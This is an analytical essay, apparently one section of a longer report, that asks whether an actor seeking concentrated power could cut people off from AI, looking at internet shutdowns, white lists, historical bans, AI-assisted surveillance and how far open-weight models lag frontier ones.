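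Russia cuts mobile service more often, but for shorter periods. *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026) reports that the VPN provider Amnezia recorded 80 disruptions in 36 regions between September 15 and October 20, 2026. They lasted from a few hours to three days, and wired connections often kept working. Amnezia has a commercial interest in publicising such restrictions, but other evidence also suggests that they are very common. Kommersant's *Over 60% of Mobile Internet Sessions in the First Half Ran with Restrictions* (2026) also reports that connections in white-list mode rose by 31% in the federal district around Moscow. Access Now's *Breaking records breaking connections internet shutdowns in EECA in 2025* (2026) links Russia's 2025 disruptions to major political events and alleged drone threats.

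### China's firewall and Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

China blocks ChatGPT and other foreign chatbots, and it has blocked Hugging Face since 2023. The American providers also refuse to serve users in China, although a Russian AI engineer quoted in *MWS AI Sees a Possible Full Block on Russians in ChatGPT and Claude* (Verpeta, 2026) says they don't always enforce this carefully. Because both sides restrict access, it is hard to tell how much use the firewall prevents by itself.

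The firewall has not kept China from using or making open models. People there can download models from ModelScope, and Alibaba publishes its Qwen models on Hugging Face even though most Chinese households can't open the site. The state allows companies approved international connections that it denies to the public. China's example is therefore encouraging for a Consolidator that wants to steer people towards approved models, but it provides little evidence about whether a firewall could deprive people of AI altogether, which China has not tried to do.

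Italy suspended ChatGPT in 2023 without using an internet shutdown or a national firewall. On March 30 the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI itself then blocked users in Italy, and it restored the service on April 28 after changing its privacy notices and age checks.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the suspension to measure what people do when they suddenly lose access to a model. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools to bypass censorship.

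Their larger follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 programmers and found more mixed effects. Less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The original figure of one half therefore deserves little weight. ChatGPT was also only four months old when Italy lost it, and few companies had built their work around it, so a similar suspension today would probably do much more damage.

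### Who gets around the restrictions

Many people use VPNs to get past firewalls, but reliable figures are scarce. Posts on X collected by Digital Impact Lab say that 75% of Iran's internet users or 83% of its people use VPNs, without giving a source for either figure. Estimates of the size of Iran's VPN market differ almost ninefold.

The same posts are more informative about who stays connected. One user remembered turning the VPN on for a minute at a time during the blackout to save data, and sometimes going four or five days without internet to afford a new connection. Others complained about "white SIM cards", mobile lines that the state exempts from filtering. People with the least money and official favour were the most likely to be offline.

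Bitcoin data suggest that a small amount of connectivity can support a lot of activity. EconoTimes reports that Bitcoin activity in Iran rose from about 20% of its usual level near the start of the 88-day cut to more than 75% by the end, while total internet traffic was still tiny. The data can't show whether ordinary households could reach their accounts, and much of the activity may have come from exempt institutions. But a Bitcoin transaction and a typed question to a hosted model both use very little data. AI use could therefore be much higher than a traffic figure below 1% suggests, at least among people with some kind of connection.

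Satellite services such as Starlink, from the American company SpaceX, have made shutdowns harder to enforce because their terminals don't use the state's gateways. On September 30, 2026, an Iranian deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, reportedly said that if Starlink became widespread, the government could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. Digital Impact Lab, which relies on posts and foreign outlets for the remark, reads it as an attempt to frighten people out of buying terminals. That seems right, since a power cut would also stop hospitals and water pumps, while terminals with batteries might stay online.

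Governments still try to block satellite internet, however. Rosson and Anthonio count 14 cuts to satellite internet in seven countries in 2025, up from four the year before. Authorities in Chad cut off two refugee camps for three days by suddenly demanding permit fees. Armed groups and authorities in Myanmar closed Starlink cafés, arrested owners and confiscated equipment. Iran made unauthorised use a crime after the June 2025 war, with penalties that may include death for people who use a terminal to act against the regime. These measures depend on finding the terminals or frightening their owners, so they rely partly on surveillance.

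Organised groups with money have coped better with shutdowns. When Thailand cut power and internet to areas just across the border in Myanmar to stop online fraud, the fraud centres kept running on Starlink and generators, and sold electricity to local people at a large markup.

### What a cut does to each kind of AI access

Cutting the network has very different effects on hosted and saved models.

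| | Full shutdown | Firewall with a blocklist | White list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hosted abroad | Stops | Stops if the state has found and listed the host | Stops unless approved |
| Model hosted in the country | Works only if domestic networks stay up | Works | Works if approved |
| Downloading a new open model | Stops | Works from any site not on the list | Works only if an approved site carries it |
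| Saved model on a local server | Works inside the building | Works | Works inside the building |
| Saved model on one's own machine | Works | Works | Works |

A blocklist can effectively stop access to a famous hosted model, since everyone knows which company runs it and at what address. It is much less effective against open models, because anyone can rent a server abroad, load the weights and offer the model under a new name, so the state would have to keep finding new hosts. These hosts would struggle to attract many users, though, because advertising would also show the censor where to find them.

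Slowing the network affects model downloads far more than conversations with hosted models. Pedler reports that during some Russian disruptions, only basic text browsing was practical. At 100 kilobits a second, downloading the compressed version of Qwen3.8 27B would take about 12 days, but a page of text from a hosted model would arrive in well under a second. A government that wanted to stop people from collecting open models but let them keep using online services could make large foreign downloads very slow.

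None of these measures removes a model that someone has already saved on their own computer. An Iranian who had saved a good open model before February 28 could have used it throughout the 88 days, as long as she had electricity, though it is unknown how many people did. A hospital or university running a model on its own server could have kept it available to everyone on its internal network.

Without a connection, these users' models can't search the web, which limits small models most because they store fewer facts. Programs that act for their users, such as by ordering parts or testing code against an online service, stop working when they need something outside the local network. People also can't pool machines in different cities to run a model too large for any one of them.

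People who are cut off also miss new releases. A three-month cutoff sets them back only three months, but one that lasted for years would have much the same effect as a halt to new open releases. It would apply to only one country, though, and someone could still carry a newer model across the border on a drive.

Perhaps the most serious loss in a shutdown is the ability to coordinate. People with good models on their own computers can still get help with their own problems, but they can't easily share what they learn, compare copies of a model, or act together against whoever cut them off. Governments usually impose shutdowns to stop people from organising, and a private AI assistant doesn't restore that ability.

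### Whether an economy that runs on AI could stay offline

The usual objection to network closure as a long-term strategy is that it would damage an economy the Consolidator wants to control. If companies rely on AI for accounting, programming and customer service, cutting the network stops their work.

This objection is strong against a full shutdown. Iran's government had a war to justify its shutdown and an economy that depended much less on AI than America's does, but it still began restoring access after 88 days. A shutdown may also hurt a government politically. Nepal's ban on social media in September 2025 set off protests, and security forces responded with lethal violence, killing more than 75 people. The government lifted the ban after four days, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards. Anger about corruption and the economy was also a major cause, so the ban alone probably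 didn't force him out.

But a state can also keep approved services running while it blocks the rest of the internet. By November 2026, Russia's white list included more than 900 services that people could use during mobile internet shutdowns, according to Kommersant's *Shadaev Says the White List Is Near Its Limit* (2026). Lifehacker's *Which Sites Are on the White List in Russia* names government portals, banks, approved news media, supermarkets, taxis and apps for monitoring blood sugar. The white list also covers Yandex's services, and Yandex is one of the four companies that lead Russian AI development. An approved Russian assistant could therefore keep working while people had no access to ChatGPT or any foreign host of open models.

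Russian law is changing in ways that would make this easier. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) describes a law in force since September that offers state support, and potentially protected markets, to developers that meet requirements on Russian ownership, local data storage and "traditional" values. The law stops short of banning foreign models. According to Izvestia's *Russia Drops Ban on Foreign Neural Networks* (2026), the final version lets organisations in sensitive fields keep using their existing foreign AI systems until 2032, provided that all data stays in Russia. Those systems could keep working even if internet connections at the border were cut, because the machines that run them would be in Russia.

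The white list has practical limits. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, said in November that it had nearly reached the size that operators' equipment can handle. Its nine hundred services cover most of what a person does on a phone, but a factory may depend on a foreign supplier's website that officials don't know about. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) reports that some approved sites carry banned material, including advertisements for VPNs, and that the ministry has targeted those sites. Wired connections often stay up when mobile service is cut, so Russia has not yet shown that a whole economy can run on approved services alone.

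AI could make those limits less important. A hosted model's provider can search the web for its users, so the state could give one approved provider an open connection and give everyone else access to that provider. People could still ask about a foreign supplier's prices or a new medical paper, but they would get only the answers the provider passed on. The white list would need far fewer entries, and most businesses would lose less than under an ordinary one.

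The cost objection is therefore weaker if the Consolidator can supply a good approved model. Blocking foreign connections would most hurt businesses that need them, such as exporters and software companies, and the Consolidator could exempt the important ones, as Iran and China already do.

### Cutting off other countries

A Consolidator would have the most control over networks in its own territory, but it could also disconnect others. Rosson and Anthonio count 18 shutdowns in 2025 imposed from outside the affected country, through airstrikes, cyberattacks, power cuts or orders to companies near a border. Small countries can be vulnerable even when nobody targets them. When Cameroon's connection failed for much of a day in October 2025, during protests over an election, the Central African Republic also lost its connection for 15 hours because its traffic runs through Cameroon. The operators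 blamed a problem with an undersea cable's landing station, but Access Now suspects tampering.

Satellite internet would be less help against an American Consolidator than it has been against the Iranian government. Starlink bypasses the internet controls of the country where the terminal is located, but SpaceX can end the service, and the US government can give orders to SpaceX. An Iranian who uses Starlink to reach a hosted American model avoids Iran's controls, but both the connection and the model are subject to US control.

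A country without large data centres would lose nearly all hosted AI if it lost its foreign connections. A country with its own data centres and a stock of open models could keep serving its population over domestic networks. China, for example, could lose every cable to the outside world and still run Kimi K3 for people in Shanghai. Cutting those cables would mainly affect foreigners who rely on Chinese AI providers.

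## Whether AI surveillance would make bans enforceable

Blocking networks doesn't stop people from running models they have already saved, so a Consolidator that wanted to end home use would have to enforce a ban on possession. Governments have often banned things that people could make, copy or hide at home, and people got around most of those bans. One common reason was that governments couldn't hire enough trustworthy people to watch everybody. AI could remove that limit.

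### Why earlier bans leaked

The United States banned making and selling alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. According to the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931), the federal Prohibition service had 2,836 enforcement staff in 1930. They had to watch 12,000 miles of shoreline, about 3,900 miles of land border and potentially 22 million households able to make alcohol (The Mob Museum, *Prohibition Agents Lacked Training, Numbers to Battle Bootleggers*), or nearly 7,800 households each.

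Many of these people were also unreliable. By mid-1930 the service had made 17,972 appointments and dismissed 1,604 people for causes such as bribery, extortion and theft, and the commission pointed out that these were only the cases that came to light. Pay was low, and about 40% of enforcement jobs changed hands in an average year. Illegal distillers counted equipment lost in raids as a business expense. They paid their workers' fines, supported the families of workers in prison and rehired the workers afterwards. The commission described a "virtual abandonment" of effective enforcement against people who made drink at home, because agents could hardly get evidence without entering houses, which made people furious.

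Prohibition still seems to have reduced drinking. Nobody recorded illegal sales, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated consumption from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. Consumption at first fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% within several years. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found that national prohibition reduced cirrhosis, a liver disease, by about 10–20%. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, however, concludes that the effect was modest and that the ban may even have increased drinking.

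The Soviet Union controlled printing, so dissidents copied banned texts on typewriters and passed them from reader to reader, a practice they called samizdat, or self-publishing. In a December 1970 report, reproduced in Bukovsky Archive's *Changes in samizdat* (2016), the KGB counted more than 400 unlicensed studies and articles on economic, political and philosophical subjects since 1965. The police had no central press to close. Readers of the *Chronicle of Current Events*, a human-rights bulletin, retyped it to meet demand, according to an interview in Triple Canopy. If one reader made five copies and each recipient did the same, the fifth round alone would produce 3,125 copies.

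The University of Toronto's *Soviet Samizdat Periodicals* lists about 300 titles from 1956 to 1986. The ban failed to eliminate dissident writing, but retyping was slow, and most Soviet citizens probably never held a copy.

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP, released in 1991, spread abroad anyway. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which could be legally exported and which foreign programmers could scan. Foreign companies also sold their own encryption products. Washington relaxed the rules substantially in 2000. Before then, the rules had affected ordinary users much more than people determined to get PGP, because for years the standard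 international versions of American web browsers had weak encryption.

American record companies sued about 35,000 people for sharing music online between 2003 and 2008. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% to 14% within months of the first lawsuits, though some people may have stopped admitting it. The share later partly recovered.

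Gary Becker's standard economic model of crime helps explain the recovery. It measures deterrence as the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. About 35 million American adults were downloading music in 2003, so the chance of a lawsuit over the whole campaign was roughly one in a thousand. If a typical settlement cost $4,000, the expected penalty was $4. Raising the odds was expensive because each lawsuit took a lawyer's time and a court order to identify the person behind an internet address. Cheap legal downloads and streaming later gave people a reason other than fear to stop.

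### A ban that largely held

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, is the usual example of a successful ban on a technology. Japanese armies had used guns on a large scale in the 16th century. The shoguns then concentrated gunmaking in a few places, controlled orders and restricted foreign trade. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made the case famous as a deliberate return from guns to swords.

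Historians have since raised serious doubts about this account. David Howell, for example, has shown that villagers kept large numbers of guns to hunt and to scare animals away from crops. The authorities registered many of these guns and generally tolerated them. Two centuries of peace also left armies with little reason to improve their weapons.

The corrected version is more useful to a Consolidator than the legend is. The shoguns left guns in the villages but prevented anyone from using them to challenge the government. They had only a few gunmakers to supervise, little foreign supply, and no domestic rival strong enough to defy them.

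| Ban | Main limits on enforcement | What cheap monitoring might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol in the United States | Few inspectors, bribery, public tolerance, smuggling | Much for illegal distilleries and borders, less for homes |
| Unlicensed copying in the Soviet Union | Evidence hidden in private homes, readers who protected one another | A good deal, if it could see inside homes |
| Encryption exports from the United States | Foreign supply, gaps in the law | Very little |
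| Music sharing in the United States | Cost of identifying and suing each person | A great deal |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Villagers' practical need for guns | Little, since the government tolerated those guns |

### The argument from cheaper attention

The case that AI would make a future ban work has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier bans leaked mostly because human labour and attention were expensive.
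2. AI makes labour and attention much cheaper.
3. Therefore a future ban could succeed where earlier ones failed.

Premise 1 fits the music lawsuits very well, Prohibition fairly well, and the encryption controls badly. A million extra inspectors inside the United States could not have stopped a programmer in Finland from writing encryption software. A ban on models has the same problem as long as a rival state publishes them.

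East Germany is an even harder case for premise 1, because its government paid for the labour. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or one for every 180, plus a larger number of part-time informers. At the same ratio, the United States would need about 1.9 million full-time officers. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. The Stasi had enough information about the opposition, but the government lacked people willing to use force on a crowd of that size, and it fell within weeks.

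So premise 1 is true of some bans, but it leaves out that even with easier monitoring, bans are still limited by suppliers abroad and by officials or citizens who refuse to cooperate.

### Bostrom's surveillance proposal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described what surveillance might look like if watching people took very little work. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is about the possibility that some future invention will make mass destruction so easy that ordinary policing can't prevent it. If one person in a million would use such an invention to destroy a city, a government would have to catch nearly all of those people before they acted.

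In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to a data centre, where AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a human officer watches the feed and can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors.

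Bostrom calculated that at about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. For the 340 million people in the United States, that would be about $48 billion a year. If each tag raised one alert a month and an officer spent five minutes reviewing it, the country would also need about 190,000 full-time reviewers. That is a tenth of the number it would need at the Stasi's ratio of staff to population, and the surveillance would be much closer. AI could take over most of the reviews.

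A tag like this would be unusually effective against private AI, because it could record someone typing to a banned model on a computer with no internet connection. Taking it off would offer little protection, since cameras can easily spot anyone without one. The difficulty would be getting everyone to put it on. In Bostrom's scenario, people accept surveillance because they have seen cities destroyed. A Consolidator that wanted to protect its own power would have no such argument, though it might invent one or exploit a real disaster.

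Bostrom offers no overall verdict on whether the world should build this system. He warns that better social control could help despots survive rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He also argues that surveillance at home would not be enough. If one state refused to monitor its citizens, it would become a haven for whatever the others had banned, so the world would need some authority able to compel every state. This is the same problem of foreign supply, which cheaper cameras don't solve.

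### What facial recognition did to unrest in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps a government control people comes from Chinese police purchases. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition reduced political unrest. They used records of 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

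Police buy more AI surveillance after protests. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) in local unrest was followed by a 0.2 standard deviation increase in AI purchases the next quarter. A simple comparison of places with and without the technology would therefore be misleading, because AI could appear to cause unrest even if it reduced it.

The researchers used the weather to get around this. Some conditions make people more likely to protest, especially on days when others are already protesting elsewhere in the country, and police can't influence those conditions. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements and their combinations. The researchers then compared how much protest-friendly weather increased unrest where police had bought a lot of AI with how much it did where they had bought little.

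A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. When police had bought AI and high-resolution cameras together, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone had no such effect, which suggests that police had lacked the people or software to interpret the pictures. AI bought by other government departments had no clear effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or more modern local governments.

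Beraja and colleagues also found that police departments hired fewer people a year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs instead of patrol jobs. This supports premise 2 quite directly.

The evidence is good but not overwhelming. The weather was effectively random, but the amount of AI in each place was not. Two of the four main estimates for AI without cameras are statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. The researchers do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability. The study measured protests, which happen in public, where cameras can see faces. A person who runs a model in a bedroom is much harder to observe, and a ban on possession would have to stop far more than a quarter of violations to achieve much.

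### Recent attempts to enforce rules with AI

Governments have begun to use AI to enforce rules that many people dislike. In March 2025, United Nations investigators reported that Iran was using drones, facial recognition and a phone app called Nazer to enforce its law requiring women to wear headscarves. Police and approved members of the public could use the app to report the number plate of a car carrying a woman without a headscarf, and the owner would automatically get a warning. The technology made some women easier to punish, but many women in Tehran continued to go out without a headscarf, and the government had already put off a harsher law for fear of unrest.

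Hungary banned the Budapest Pride march in 2025 and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. On June 28 a crowd that organisers put at well over 100,000 marched anyway, the largest in the event's history. The police then announced that they would not penalise those who took part. Fining so many people would have badly hurt the government politically a year before an election.

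The United States has used AI against a smaller and weaker group. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was using AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, and planned to cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Reading that many accounts by hand would probably have been too expensive. The students were also easy to punish, because the department could cancel a visa by administrative decision.

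The difference between these cases probably depends more on politics than on the quality of the software. AI helps enforcement most when offenders are few, isolated or dependent on the state. In the first weeks of a ban on private models, a Consolidator might face millions of offenders, and even if it could identify them all, it would still need a way to punish them.

### Finding 10,000 users among 100 million households

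Suppose 10,000 of 100 million households secretly use a model despite the ban. The Consolidator has an automated test that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other households.

The test flags 9,900 of the 10,000 users. It also flags 1% of the 99,990,000 innocent households, which is 999,900. Only about one flagged household in a hundred is guilty. Innocent households outnumber guilty ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a 1% error rate produces more false alarms than there are offenders.

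This common objection to mass surveillance was strong when a person had to examine every alarm. If investigators spent ten hours on each of one million flagged households at $50 an hour, the work would cost about $500 million. If an AI agent could review each household's purchases, messages and electricity use for $1, it would cost about $1 million.

Suppose the automated follow-up is as accurate as the original test and makes independent mistakes. The Consolidator applies it only to households that every previous test has flagged:

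| Tests applied | Users still flagged | Innocent households still flagged | Guilty share of those flagged | Users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,900 | 999,900 | 1% | 100 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 9,999 | 49.5% | 199 |
| 3 | 9,703 | 100 | 99% | 297 |

After three tests, police would have to search only about 9,800 homes, and nearly all of those searches would find something. But the Consolidator would miss 297 users instead of 100, because each test misses a few more.

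It is generous to assume that the tests' errors are independent. Every test that relies on hardware or electricity may flag a family that edits video on a powerful graphics card, however often the Consolidator repeats it. If a tenth of the original false alarms were of this kind, about 100,000 innocent households would still be flagged after three tests, and only one flagged household in eleven would be guilty. Better follow-up would need a different kind of evidence, such as recordings from a microphone in the room or the files on the computer.

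A Consolidator might not care about false alarms, though. They are a decisive objection for a government that respects its citizens' rights, but for one that doesn't, they mainly mean more homes to search. If the 10,000 search teams imagined earlier for gaming cards searched only the homes flagged by the first test, they would need about ten days instead of 1,000.

False alarms would also add up over time. If the Consolidator ran the first test every month and the test's mistakes were random, it would flag about 11% of innocent households at least once in a year. With 11 million families under suspicion, many people who never wanted a private model would have reason to resent the ban.

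### Traces of a model at home

No known test can find hidden models with close to 99% reliability. A person who runs Qwen3.8 27B on a gaming card needs no internet connection, and the card draws about as much power as it does for a demanding game. An electricity meter might show that someone used a powerful computer, but not what for. Purchase records can narrow the search, as they can for large clusters of chips, but they would still point to millions of gamers.

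Scanning the computer itself would give much better evidence. A government could order operating system makers to add a scanner for model files. In 2021 Apple announced a plan for iPhones to check photos against a list of known child-abuse images before uploading them, but it dropped the plan the following year after security experts and privacy groups objected. A scanner for models would be harder to build, because people alter models and can encrypt the files. But a model must be unencrypted in memory while it runs, and generating text involves reading the same weights over and over, a pattern that a scanner might recognise.

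A careful user could avoid such a scanner by keeping an old computer offline, so that it never received the update. The Consolidator might also break into computers remotely, which AI makes easier, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face suggests. Remote break-ins don't work on an offline computer either.

Most people are not that careful. They would leave their main computer online, forget to turn off automatic updates, or tell a friend about the model. A former spouse or an angry colleague could report them, as informers did long before AI. A scanner on ordinary computers could therefore end most casual use while missing the few who prepared for it. Similarly, the encryption rules weakened ordinary browsers but did not stop people from getting PGP.

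People who escape detection might also get little use from their models. The test can't detect a model on an unplugged drive, but if the owner never dares to run it, the Consolidator has already denied her the use of it.

### Whether hidden users' AI would protect them

People who used AI in secret could also use it to avoid detection. They could use a saved model to learn which files and settings would give them away, to write software that disguises their computer's activity, or to rewrite messages so that nobody could recognise their style. Samizdat typists had to learn such precautions from one another, at some risk.

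This would help, but the user has the harder task, because they must evade every test every day and the Consolidator needs to catch them only once. The user also can't check whether a disguise works, because the detector is secret and failure means arrest. The Consolidator can use its own computers to run the same open models its opponents have saved and train the detector to recognise them. It can also offer fake downloads and see who takes them.

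The Consolidator's AI has the largest advantage against people who try to organise, because they have to communicate, recruit and trust strangers. But a user who only wants private help can avoid almost everything that would expose her.

### Who would carry out the searches

Enforcement has usually depended on many people being willing to carry it out. In the Prohibition service, dismissals for misconduct equaled about 9% of appointments, and Budapest's police backed away from fining a huge crowd. A Consolidator's own officers might keep models at home or warn friends before a raid.

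Better detection reduces this dependence, because a government that knows where to look needs fewer officers. It would need 140 teams to search 9,800 homes in a week, with each team searching ten homes a day. It could choose their members for loyalty, pay them very well and use AI to watch them for bribery. Prohibition's administrators had to hire thousands of poorly paid agents and could not do any of this.

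A computer could impose some punishments without any officers, such as freezing a suspect's bank account, cancelling her driving licence or ending her access to the approved AI service she needs for work. The state could do this cheaply, and to a million people as easily as to a thousand. It would also punish many innocent people unless the tests were very accurate.

Automatic penalties stop working if enough people defy them together. Freezing a million accounts would hurt shops, landlords and employers who had done nothing wrong, and someone would still have to disperse any crowd in the street. In Leipzig, that job fell to people who could decide not to shoot. Armed drones and robots that always followed orders would remove that protection, and they would do more to make a ban enforceable than any improvement in detecting models. Until a Consolidator has such machines in large numbers,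 it can probably suppress scattered private use of AI, but it would need many people's obedience to suppress use that millions openly defended.

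## Whether older open models remain a counterweight

Suppose enforcement fails, and millions of people still run the open models of 2026, while the Consolidator keeps building better models and publishes none. How much power the old models still give people depends on what people use them for.

### Threshold value and positional value

A model has threshold value for a task if it only has to be good enough at it. A model that translates a medicine label correctly in 2026 will still translate it correctly in 2036, whatever other models exist by then. Positional value depends on how a model compares with the best one. A trading program that was once the fastest in the market starts losing money when a competitor gets a faster one, even though it works as well as before.

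Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. That model still works just as well for them when leading models improve. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) similarly predicts that open models will spread in repetitive automation, where a model that can do a task now will still be able to do it later.

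Many uses have both kinds of value:

| Use | Where a good enough model will do | Where the better model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching and translation | Nearly everything | Competing for work with people who have better tools |
| Software security | Fixing flaws that somebody has reported | Finding unknown flaws before an attacker does |
| Law | Understanding a contract, writing a complaint | Arguing in court against a side with a better model |
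| Research | Applying known methods | Getting a discovery, a patent or a weapon first |
| Markets | Bookkeeping, ordering stock | Trading, undercutting competitors |
| War | Maintaining vehicles, planning supplies | Hacking, targeting, deception |
| Organising | Writing leaflets, keeping accounts | Hiding plans from the Consolidator's AI |

The middle column covers most of what people need from AI in daily life. But a counterweight has to work against an opponent, and most uses that involve an opponent are in the last column.

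### How far open models lag now

Published estimates of the lag between open and closed models range from two months to eight. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the time between the release of each open model's weights and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on a general index. Mozilla instead compared the length of tasks that models can complete, using data from the evaluator METR.

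Other estimates come from two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short hacking tasks and some longer simulated attacks on company networks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers programming, science and mathematics. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier CAISI result. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

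| Source | What it measures | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon's Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Open models in general | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Digital Watch | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
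| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the best-known evaluation of K3, reports that the model reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a test of building attacks on 41 known browser flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The assessment gives no figure in months, but Chris McGuire told Froman that it put K3 closer to six months behind. That estimate is plausible, but K3's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark and has a wide margin of error.

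K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, did better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks and that neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 came out on June 9 and K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, a lag of about five months.

### Why the measures differ

How far open models lag depends heavily on the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks and eight months behind on CAISI's general measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months on its general index, but about seven on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Open models also seem to do worse on long tasks than on short ones. AISI treats the long-task results as weaker evidence, because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks and can't tell whether a model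 that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to stay with a plan.

Public tests may overstate how capable open models are, because developers can tune for them and the answers can end up in training data. On a public set of programming problems, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 42% and 61%.

Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. A Consolidator would have private models too, so open models would probably lag behind it by longer than his figures.

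Training methods may also explain why K3 trails further on hacking than it does overall. American officials accuse Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the hacking results support the allegation. American hosted models refuse many hacking requests, so distillation would copy less of that skill. If distillation accounts for much of the progress in open models, a Consolidator could slow that progress just by closing its hosted models to outsiders.

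### Why leaders stay ahead as abilities spread

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) explain how AI can spread widely without the leaders losing their lead. They model compute efficiency, which is how capable an AI system developers can train for a given amount of spending on compute. Efficiency rises as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. In their example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

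As AI becomes more efficient, more people can afford a given ability (the access effect), and everyone can get a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

Suppose the cost of any given ability falls tenfold every two years, and three developers always spend $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000 on a model. Today only the richest developer can afford some ability X. The second can afford it after four years and the third after eight. By then, the richest developer's $1 billion buys what would cost $10 trillion today, so although all three have X, its lead in what its spending can buy is as large as before.

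The value of this lead depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues note that programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further improvement adds almost no value. They call this a performance ceiling, and older models that reach it remain nearly as useful as newer ones. In zero-sum competition, such as trading or a lawsuit, they expect leaders to keep winning even when their advantage is small.

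CAISI's results show the tests on which GLM-5.2 scores close to the maximum. They compare it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics | 99% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91% | 93% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 42% | 80% |
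| Hacking puzzles | 39% | 66% |
| Building attacks from known flaws | 21% | 57% |

The weaker model would work just as well for help with mathematics homework, but much worse for defending a network. GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability is similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February, so the last two rows roughly compare the frontier in February with the frontier in April. The difference between them suggests that two months of progress can matter a great deal.

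The model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new efficiency, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. Open releases break the last assumption in favour of people with little money, who get a finished model without training it. A Consolidator that stopped releases would remove this benefit. It could also take most new chips and keep its algorithms secret, which would break the other two assumptions in its own favour. Pilz and colleagues note that large developers have already increased their spending much faster than others and may have efficiency advances they keep to themselves.

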